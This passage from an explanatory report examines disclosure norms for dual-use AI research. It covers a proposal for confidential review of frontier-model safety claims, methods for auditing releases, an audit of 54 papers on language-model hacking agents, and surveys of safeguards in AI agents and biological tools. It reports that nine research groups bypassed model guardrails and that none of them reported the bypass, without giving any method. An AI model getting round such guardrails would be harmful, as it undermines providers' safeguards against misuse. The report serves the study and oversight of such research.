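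Both studies are biased towards people who care about ethics, because participants agreed to spend about an hour discussing it. Counting statements also stops being informative once every paper must have one, so Hantke and colleagues left 2025 out of their keyword analysis. Neither the counts nor the interviews show how often a conference's rules led a group to change what it released. A conference could find out by comparing the release plan in each flagged submission with the files the authors eventually published.

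### A proposal for confidential evidence

USENIX Security's exceptions let authors withhold dangerous files but give reviewers no way to check the claims that depend on them. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes a remedy for papers claiming that a highly capable model is safe enough to release, stays below some danger threshold or has adequate safeguards. Governments and companies rely on such claims, yet outsiders often can't repeat the tests behind them. For instance, a paper might report that experts found a model gave no dangerous help with biological weapons, without publishing the test questions or the definition of "dangerous".

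Authors of such papers would list each safety claim, the evidence needed to check it, and exactly which version of the model they tested and under what conditions. Five new checklist questions would cover these points, including whether each number comes with a measure of uncertainty. For each claim, the authors would choose one of three forms of disclosure:

| Disclosure | When authors may choose it | Who can check the evidence | What the paper may claim |
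|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Publication adds no material risk | Anyone | Whatever the evidence supports |
| Controlled | Publication is risky, but confidential review is possible | A confidential panel, which publishes its assessment | A strong claim with qualifications |
| Restricted | Even confidential review is not possible | Nobody in the review process | Background only, and never that a model is safe to release |

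The best part of the proposal is its restriction on claims, which lets authors withhold evidence but not use it as proof. Ordinary reviewers can enforce this without a panel or secure server, because they can see whether a conclusion depends on evidence that nobody may examine. Vishwarupe and colleagues would introduce the checklist and the list of claims in the first year and test the panel only in the second.

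They illustrate the panel's work with an invented paper that tests a model on 2,400 dangerous prompts. The panel accepts the claim that the model stays below the threshold, but notes two facts that the final score doesn't show: the automatic judge disagreed with most human raters on about 8% of a sample, and nobody tested the model as part of an agent.

#### The burden on reviewers

In the pilot, five to seven people would review at most five papers a year. Vishwarupe and colleagues estimate 40 to 60 hours of work per paper for the whole panel, or 200 to 300 hours for all five. Each member would spend roughly 30 to 60 hours, on top of their normal job and within a conference's review period. This is feasible for a pilot, but fifty papers would take 2,000 to 3,000 hours, and few people have the right expertise.

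The proposal would save time by letting a single expert handle sensitive but harmless material, such as a company's private test software. Evidence about hacking, deception or biological weapons would still need the full panel. If too many papers arrived, NeurIPS would reserve the panel for the claims likely to have the most influence, and send others to partner organisations such as government AI safety institutes. These organisations would also provide the secure computers. The cost estimate assumes that they would take on the work for a conference, which is uncertain.

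Vishwarupe and colleagues are inconsistent about which papers the rule would cover. At one point they include any paper that reports an evaluation of autonomous hacking, whatever the result, which would cover the invented group's paper and a great many others. Elsewhere they limit the rule to papers that argue for a release decision, a threshold or the adequacy of safeguards, which would exclude a paper that only reports how often an agent succeeds. NeurIPS would have to choose between these definitions before it could estimate the workload.

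Even the first year would add some work. Most authors would need only minutes to say they make no such claim, but the others might need several hours, and reviewers would have to read what they wrote. Interviewees in the CISPA study already worried that serving on ethics committees takes people away from ordinary reviewing.

#### Keeping the evidence secret

Panel members would sign confidentiality agreements and examine the material in a secure environment, without making local copies. The host would log their access. This is much safer than handing out copies, as Meta did with LLaMA. A panel member could still remember or write down a dangerous prompt, so this arrangement protects large files such as model weights better than short text.

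The agreements would contain termination clauses tied to the paper's publication or rejection. Ending the duty of secrecy at that point, if that is what the clauses do, is a mistake because dangerous prompts stay dangerous after the conference.

Anonymity is harder to protect. The host would need to know the authors' names to receive their files, but the panel would get a package with the names removed. This may work for a university group, but is less likely to work for a leading AI company, since the panel's experts could often recognise a model from its answers. Panel members would also have to withdraw if they had written a paper with an author in the past five years or had recent funding from the author's organisation. These withdrawal rules are good, but in a small field they could leave a panel of five without enough members.

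Companies could avoid the proposed requirements by publishing their safety claims on their own websites, as they often do now. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies value the credibility of peer review, and that readers learn something about a claim if the company can't show its evidence even to a confidential panel. The reply is fair, but the proposal's effect would still be limited, because NeurIPS can set standards only for the claims submitted to it, and many of the most important ones may never be submitted.

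The hypothetical group would benefit more than a company from such a panel. A sceptic might suspect the group of exaggerating the danger of its weights to make the paper more impressive. Until a conference offers confidential review, the group could ask a researcher at another university to repeat the network test on the group's server and write a short account of the result. It could give reviewers the account without the researcher's name, then add the name to the published paper.

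## Auditing published releases against the norms

Conference review ends when the paper appears, but outsiders can then compare the paper, the code and the licence with the norms. An audit does this for many releases to find out how common a practice is.

### How to audit from public material

Suppose an auditor wants to know how often researchers who build hacking agents report guardrail bypasses to the model's provider. The auditor first decides which papers to include, then runs a search and records the query and date so that others can repeat it. The search must not favour one kind of research group. Searching for "responsible disclosure" would mostly find careful researchers, while searching code repositories would miss everyone who withheld their code.

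The auditor next writes a codebook, which specifies the evidence that earns each code. Four codes are enough for most practices:

| Code | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Evidence shows that the researchers did it | The paper gives the date on which they told the provider |
| Absent | Evidence shows that they should have done it and did not | They confirm that they told nobody |
| Not found | They should have done it, but nothing public shows whether they did | The paper describes a bypass but mentions no report |
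| Not applicable | They had no reason to do it | The agent worked without a bypass |

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) made the same distinctions in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of commercial agents. They wrote "None found" where they found no public information, "None" for a confirmed absence and "Not applicable" where a field was irrelevant.

The "not applicable" code matters most when the auditor calculates a percentage. Suppose 40 of 50 papers involve no bypass, and for two of the other ten, the researchers reported the bypass. The reporting rate is 20% (two of ten). An auditor who divides by all 50 papers gets 4%, and one who counts the 40 papers as compliant gets 84%.

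A second person should code the same material without seeing the first person's answers, and the auditor should publish how often the two coders disagreed. In the audit by Staufer and colleagues, a second annotator reviewed all 1,350 entries and found discrepancies in 37. The team also archived its web sources, since a company can rewrite a policy page after the audit.

Finally, the auditor asks the researchers about gaps in the public record. Suppose the record shows that eight of 20 groups (40%) reported a bypass. The auditor writes to the other 12, and five reply. Three say they reported it privately and two say they did not. If the replies are true, the real rate is between 55% (11 of 20) and 90% (18 of 20), depending on the seven groups that did not answer. The auditor should keep private answers separate from public evidence, because otherwise groups that answer emails will look more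 responsible than groups that don't.

### Fifty-four papers on hacking agents

Happe and Cito (2026), in *Recognition Without Mitigation*, audited 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 on agents much like the invented group's. They included only papers that presented such an agent as their main contribution and reported results from running it. Systems that ask a person to approve each command also qualified. They excluded benchmarks, chatbots that only give advice, and programs that only write exploits.

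On 8 June 2026 they searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, and kept 35 of the 215 results. Many papers in this field appear only as preprints, so they also screened 186 papers that cited either of two early, influential papers, and added 19 of them.

Happe and Cito derived ten of their eleven dimensions from the Menlo Report and the 2026 rules of six security conferences, and added one about future models themselves. Happe coded the papers and discussed difficult cases with Cito. As a check, two language models applied the same codebook, and both researchers reviewed every conflict. They don't report how often the codes conflicted. Five of the 54 papers are their own, including one on Cochise, and it would have been better for an outsider to code those.

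Nine of the dimensions use a scale from explicit to absent:

| Dimension | What counts as explicit | Explicit | Partial | Absent | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics section | A separate section | 20 | 17 | 17 | – |
| Stakeholders | At least two, with their benefits | 30 | 24 | 0 | – |
| Harms and benefits | Weighing them and stating a decision | 4 | 20 | 30 | – |
| Dual use | A concrete example or impact | 19 | 12 | 23 | – |
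| Future models | A forecast that includes harm | 2 | 7 | 45 | – |
| Protection of the experiment | Two separate measures | 18 | 31 | 5 | – |
| Ethics review | Review by a board | 0 | 1 | 9 | 44 |
| Disclosure of new software flaws | A documented report | 1 | 0 | 0 | 53 |
| Advice for defenders | Advice specific to language-model attackers | 4 | 13 | 37 | – |

Researchers described at least one safeguard for their own experiments, such as an isolated network or human approval of commands, in 49 papers (91%). They gave defenders advice in only 17 (31%), and most of it was general. Every paper named somebody who would benefit. The most common argument, in 39 papers, was that human testers are scarce or that the tool would make security testing more widely available.

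The results in the ethics review row depend heavily on how auditors decide whether review applies to a paper. Four of the nine papers coded "absent" involved an agent that reached a dedicated test system over the public internet. Happe and Cito think a board should review such work because an accident could affect outsiders, but a board that considers only human subjects would probably disagree. They also moved one paper from "not applicable" to "partial" because its researchers had mentioned an ethics screening, even though the screening found that no board was needed. An auditor should decide whether a practice applies before checking whether anyone followed it. Otherwise, among researchers in the same position, only those who mention a review are counted.

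The other two dimensions use categories. Nine groups (17%) bypassed a model's guardrails, three (6%) chose a model with weaker safeguards, and the dimension did not apply to the remaining 42 papers. None of the nine papers on bypasses mentions a report to the provider. One possible reason is that researchers see bypasses as a normal by-product of their work, as Happe and Cito suggest. Another is that many reporting programmes don't accept them, as Piao and colleagues found. Three groups did contact a provider about dangerous capabilities they had observed.

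The last dimension concerns what researchers released:

| Release | Papers |
|---|---|
| Source code public | 21 (39%) |
| Attack prompts in the paper, but no full code | 6 (11%) |
| Withheld or gated for stated security reasons | 4 (7%) |
| No statement about availability | 23 (43%) |

Happe and Cito label the last 23 papers "not applicable", although every group had to decide whether to release its code. "Not found" would be more accurate. When they compare groups that released material with groups that withheld it, they count all 23 as having withheld it. Some of these groups may have put code online without mentioning it in the paper, and a search of code repositories could find it.

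### Recognising a risk and acting on it

The audit's main result is that researchers recognised dual use in 31 of the 54 papers (57%) but reported a concrete countermeasure in only eight (15%). Happe and Cito count three kinds of action as concrete: disclosing a vulnerability or bypass, restricting access to the release, and giving defensive advice specific to language-model attackers. Four of the eight groups restricted access. The other four gave specific advice, and one of them also disclosed a software flaw.

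Happe and Cito describe this as a gap of roughly 4 to 1, because 31 divided by eight is 3.9. But both rates are shares of all 54 papers, and one of the eight countermeasures comes from a paper that doesn't mention dual use. The ratio therefore does not show how often researchers who recognised the risk acted on it. If all eight countermeasures had come from papers that never mentioned dual use, the ratio would still be about 4 to 1, although nobody who recognised the risk had reported doing anything concrete. Separating the two groups of papers answers the question directly:

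| | Papers | Concrete countermeasure | Concrete countermeasure or general advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual use recognised | 31 | 7 (23%) | 16 (52%) |
| Dual use not recognised | 23 | 1 (4%) | 2 (9%) |
| All papers | 54 | 8 (15%) | 18 (33%) |

(Happe and Cito print 17 in the bottom right cell, but their subgroups add up to 18, which also fits their 33%.)

Researchers who recognised dual use were more likely to offer at least general advice. If the two were unrelated, a difference this large would arise by chance about once in a thousand samples (p = 0.001). The difference for concrete countermeasures could easily be due to chance (p = 0.12), since there are only eight of them.

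With so few papers, the percentages are also imprecise. If the 54 papers were a random sample of a larger literature, the 95% confidence intervals (by Wilson's method) would be:

| Result | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised dual use | 31 of 54 (57%) | 44 to 70% |
| Concrete countermeasure, all papers | 8 of 54 (15%) | 8 to 27% |
| Concrete countermeasure, where dual use was recognised | 7 of 31 (23%) | 11 to 40% |
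| Reported a guardrail bypass | 0 of 9 (0%) | 0 to 30% |

These intervals do not cover coding mistakes. If the auditors had wrongly accepted two of the eight countermeasures, the 15% would fall to 11%.

The definition of a countermeasure matters even more. Counting general advice, such as installing updates, reduces the ratio to less than 2 to 1. Happe and Cito also calculate the most charitable case. They assume that all 23 groups that said nothing about availability were withholding their code to prevent abuse, and that anyone who protected their own experiment had also recognised dual use. On these assumptions, 52 groups recognised the risk and 38 acted, a ratio of 1.4 to 1, which still leaves 16 of the 54 groups (30%) with no countermeasure. The second assumption is too generous, because a researcher may isolate an agent to avoid accidents without considering criminal use.

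The codebook would also produce an odd result for the invented group. Each paper gets one code for release conditions, so the public scaffold would probably earn the code for an open release, even though the group keeps its weights on a private server. The group's draft ethics statement contains no advice for defenders, but the group would still count as having a concrete countermeasure because it reported the flaw in the remote-access product. That report protects the product's users but does nothing to prevent misuse of the scaffold. If the agent had found no flaw, the same release might count as having no countermeasure. A better codebook would give each artefact its own row and record which harm each countermeasure addresses.

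Researchers who released code or prompts recognised dual use more often (19 of 27) than those counted as withholding them (12 of 27), so an open release is weak evidence that researchers overlooked misuse. Papers found only through the preprint search discussed ethics about 1.5 times as often as those from Scopus, but none of the differences between these two sets was statistically significant.

### University agents in the AI Agent Index

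*The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) covers agents of all kinds, including those that write software, operate a computer or control a robot. It documents 67 systems available in 2024, 18 from academic projects and 49 from companies. The researchers filled in a 33-field card for each system from public information, then sent the draft to the developer for correction. Developers replied for 36% of the systems.

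Developers had released code for 33 of the 67 systems. Academic developers had done so for 16 of their 18 systems (89%), and companies for 17 of their 49 (35%). The academic figure probably overstates how often academic groups publish their code, because Casper and colleagues included only systems that were open source or already deployed, for example as commercial products. An agent that a university group built and kept private was not eligible.

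Of the 67 systems, 13 (19%) had a public safety policy, meaning a developer's written rules for assessing and limiting the harm its system may cause. Five had published internal safety evaluations and six had external ones. Casper and colleagues don't say how many of the 13 policies came from academic projects. At least one came from Microsoft, whose card they reprint as an example, so anywhere from zero to 12 of the 18 academic systems could have had one. The overall 19% is not a reliable estimate for universities, because companies may publish such policies much more or much less often.

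The AI Agent Index website offers the raw data and all 67 cards, each of which records the developer's type and safety policies. An auditor could calculate the missing number from them, but would first have to decide what counts as an academic policy. A university's general rules on research ethics apply to every project but may not mention agents, and a group of four people may assess its releases carefully without publishing any rules. Staufer and colleagues recall that academic groups had a high response rate in 2024, so the cards may be more complete for universities than for companies.

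The 2025 edition can't update these figures, because it covers 30 widely used products. To qualify, an agent had to meet at least one measure of influence:

- at least 10,000 searches, or 20,000 stars on GitHub for an open-source project
- a developer worth at least $1 billion
- a developer that belonged to certain industry groups or had signed certain safety commitments

To be included in the AI Agent Index, an agent also had to be a general-purpose public product usable without programming skills. The index lists no university among the developers of its 30 products. The invented group's agent would be ineligible even if it became famous, because it only tests networks.

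In the 2025 edition of the AI Agent Index, 15 of the 30 products (50%) had a published safety framework, up from 19% a year earlier. Large companies dominate the new sample and could account for the whole increase. The questions also changed, and only nine fields stayed the same, according to the Index. To measure a trend among universities, someone would have to apply the 2024 criteria to the agents that universities have released since then.

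The newer edition shows that limited safety reporting isn't confined to small research groups. Staufer and colleagues found no published results from internal safety tests for 25 of the 30 products, and no information about outside testing for 23. They found published safety evaluations of the agent itself, rather than the model inside it, for only four. They worked only from public information and did not test the agents, so some developers may have done more than they published.

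### Safeguards in biological tools

Biological AI tools perform tasks such as designing proteins or predicting how a virus will mutate. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports more concern about open-source tools, including those from academia and research institutes, than about tools from drug companies, which already restrict access to much of their work.

In *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, Villalobos and Atanasov surveyed more than 360 biological models for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development. Fewer than 3% had any safeguards, which is roughly ten models at most. Many of the others may be too harmless to need a safeguard, so this figure doesn't show how many models lacked one they needed. If only 60 of the models could help someone do serious damage, and all ten models with safeguards were among them, then 17% of the models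 that needed a safeguard would have one. An auditor would have to judge how dangerous each model is before calculating that rate.

Epoch AI has since enlarged its database, and *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models. Staff reviewed 72 of them by hand because they were especially prominent. For the rest, a language model extracted the information, including any safeguards, from the papers. This makes a large survey practical, but it can miss a safeguard that appears only on a download page. Outsiders also can't freely check the results, because they have to request access to the safeguards data, according to Epoch AI's *Biology AI Models Documentation*. This restriction may be justified, since a list of dangerous models without safeguards would help people who want to misuse them.

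RAND, a policy research organisation, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience assessed 57 state-of-the-art AI biological tools for dangerous capabilities in their Global Risk Index, according to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*. They rated 13 (23%) "Red", meaning high concern, and another 15 "Amber", meaning that each needs a follow-up assessment. Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues point out in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that the index doesn't disclose which tools were assessed. Outsiders therefore can't check a rating or count how many of the 13 came from universities.

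RAND's 23% applies only to the advanced tools it chose, and the few safeguards that Epoch AI found may belong to the most dangerous tools. The two surveys together therefore don't show that about a quarter of biological tools are dangerous and that almost none of those have safeguards. To find out how many dangerous tools lack safeguards, somebody would need to record both the danger and the safeguards for the same set of tools.

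Even that would not show whether the safeguards work. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model* argues that a catalogue can record whether a developer reports safeguards but may not show what the model enables people to do. RAND itself calls existing assessments "mostly static and descriptive".

### Compliance and prevented harm

An audit can measure what researchers report, what they do, or how much harm their precautions prevent, and these can differ widely. A group may tell a provider about a bypass but forget to mention it in the paper, or promise code on request and then ignore every request. A group can follow every rule and still release something that causes serious harm.

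| Audit | Evidence | What it measures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happe and Cito | 54 papers | What researchers reported | Anything they did without reporting it |
| AI Agent Index, both editions | Public documents and developers' replies | What developers disclose, including whether code is available | Whether developers follow their own policies |
| Epoch AI | Mostly papers | Whether developers report safeguards | Whether the safeguards work |
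| RAND's index | Assessments of 57 tools | How much a tool could help with misuse | What its developers did to prevent misuse |

None of these audits measures how much harm was prevented. Happe and Cito say that they judge only what is visible in the papers, and that when they mark a practice as missing, they are pointing out a gap in reporting, not accusing anyone.

An auditor can check some conduct directly. It is easy to see whether code is public. The auditor can also search published logs for prompts that the researchers meant to withhold, or apply for gated access and record how long the answer takes. With the researchers' permission, a provider could confirm when it received a report. These checks take much longer than reading a paper, so an auditor might do them for a random tenth of the sample.

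Measuring prevented harm is harder still, because it requires estimating what would have happened without the precaution. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) notes that some biological tools rely on restricted access, licences, trusted-user programmes or filtered training data, but warns that AI agents may increasingly help people imitate a restricted tool or restore a capability that developers removed. A survey would record such a tool as having a safeguard, even if the safeguard no longer prevented much.

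Comparing gated releases with open ones can also be misleading, because researchers are more likely to restrict dangerous artefacts. Suppose criminals would misuse 20% of dangerous artefacts without a gate and 10% with one, but only 2% of low-risk artefacts without a gate. If researchers gate all the dangerous artefacts and none of the low-risk ones, the misuse rate will be five times as high among gated releases as among open ones. An auditor who compares only these two rates may conclude that gates are useless or harmful, even though they halved the misuse of dangerous artefacts.

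An experiment could avoid this problem by having testers of similar skill try the same attacks on a practice network, half of them with everything the group produced and half with only what it published. If 40% succeed with the complete set and 15% with the published part, withholding the rest substantially lowered the success rate for people of that skill. The experiment would not show how many criminals would have tried, or how soon they could have found a substitute for the withheld material.

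Happe and Cito call their results a baseline because most of the 54 papers they coded appeared before the 2026 conference rules applied. To study the effect of those rules, an auditor could also code later papers with the same codebook and compare them with papers from conferences that didn't change their rules. Only 37% of the 54 papers have a separate ethics section, and the share will almost certainly be higher among later papers at conferences that require one.

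Happe and Cito doubt that countermeasures will become equally common. Authors can meet most of the new requirements by describing who might be harmed. An agent that attacks only an isolated network usually needs no ethics review, and one that uses known attacks finds no new flaws to disclose. Happe and Cito therefore want conferences to ask researchers which concrete steps prevent misuse and what remaining harm they accept. They would also require researchers to include advice for defenders and report guardrail bypasses to providers.

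Audits can encourage superficial compliance. Casper and colleagues worried that developers would disclose just enough to look good in an index, which is partly why they did not publish scores. The same could happen with a public codebook for papers, since a group that knows auditors look for advice to defenders can add a sentence about installing updates. Happe and Cito's codebook limits this by giving such general advice only a partial code, but a group could copy more specific advice from another paper just as easily. An auditor would have to test whether that advice stops the group's agent.
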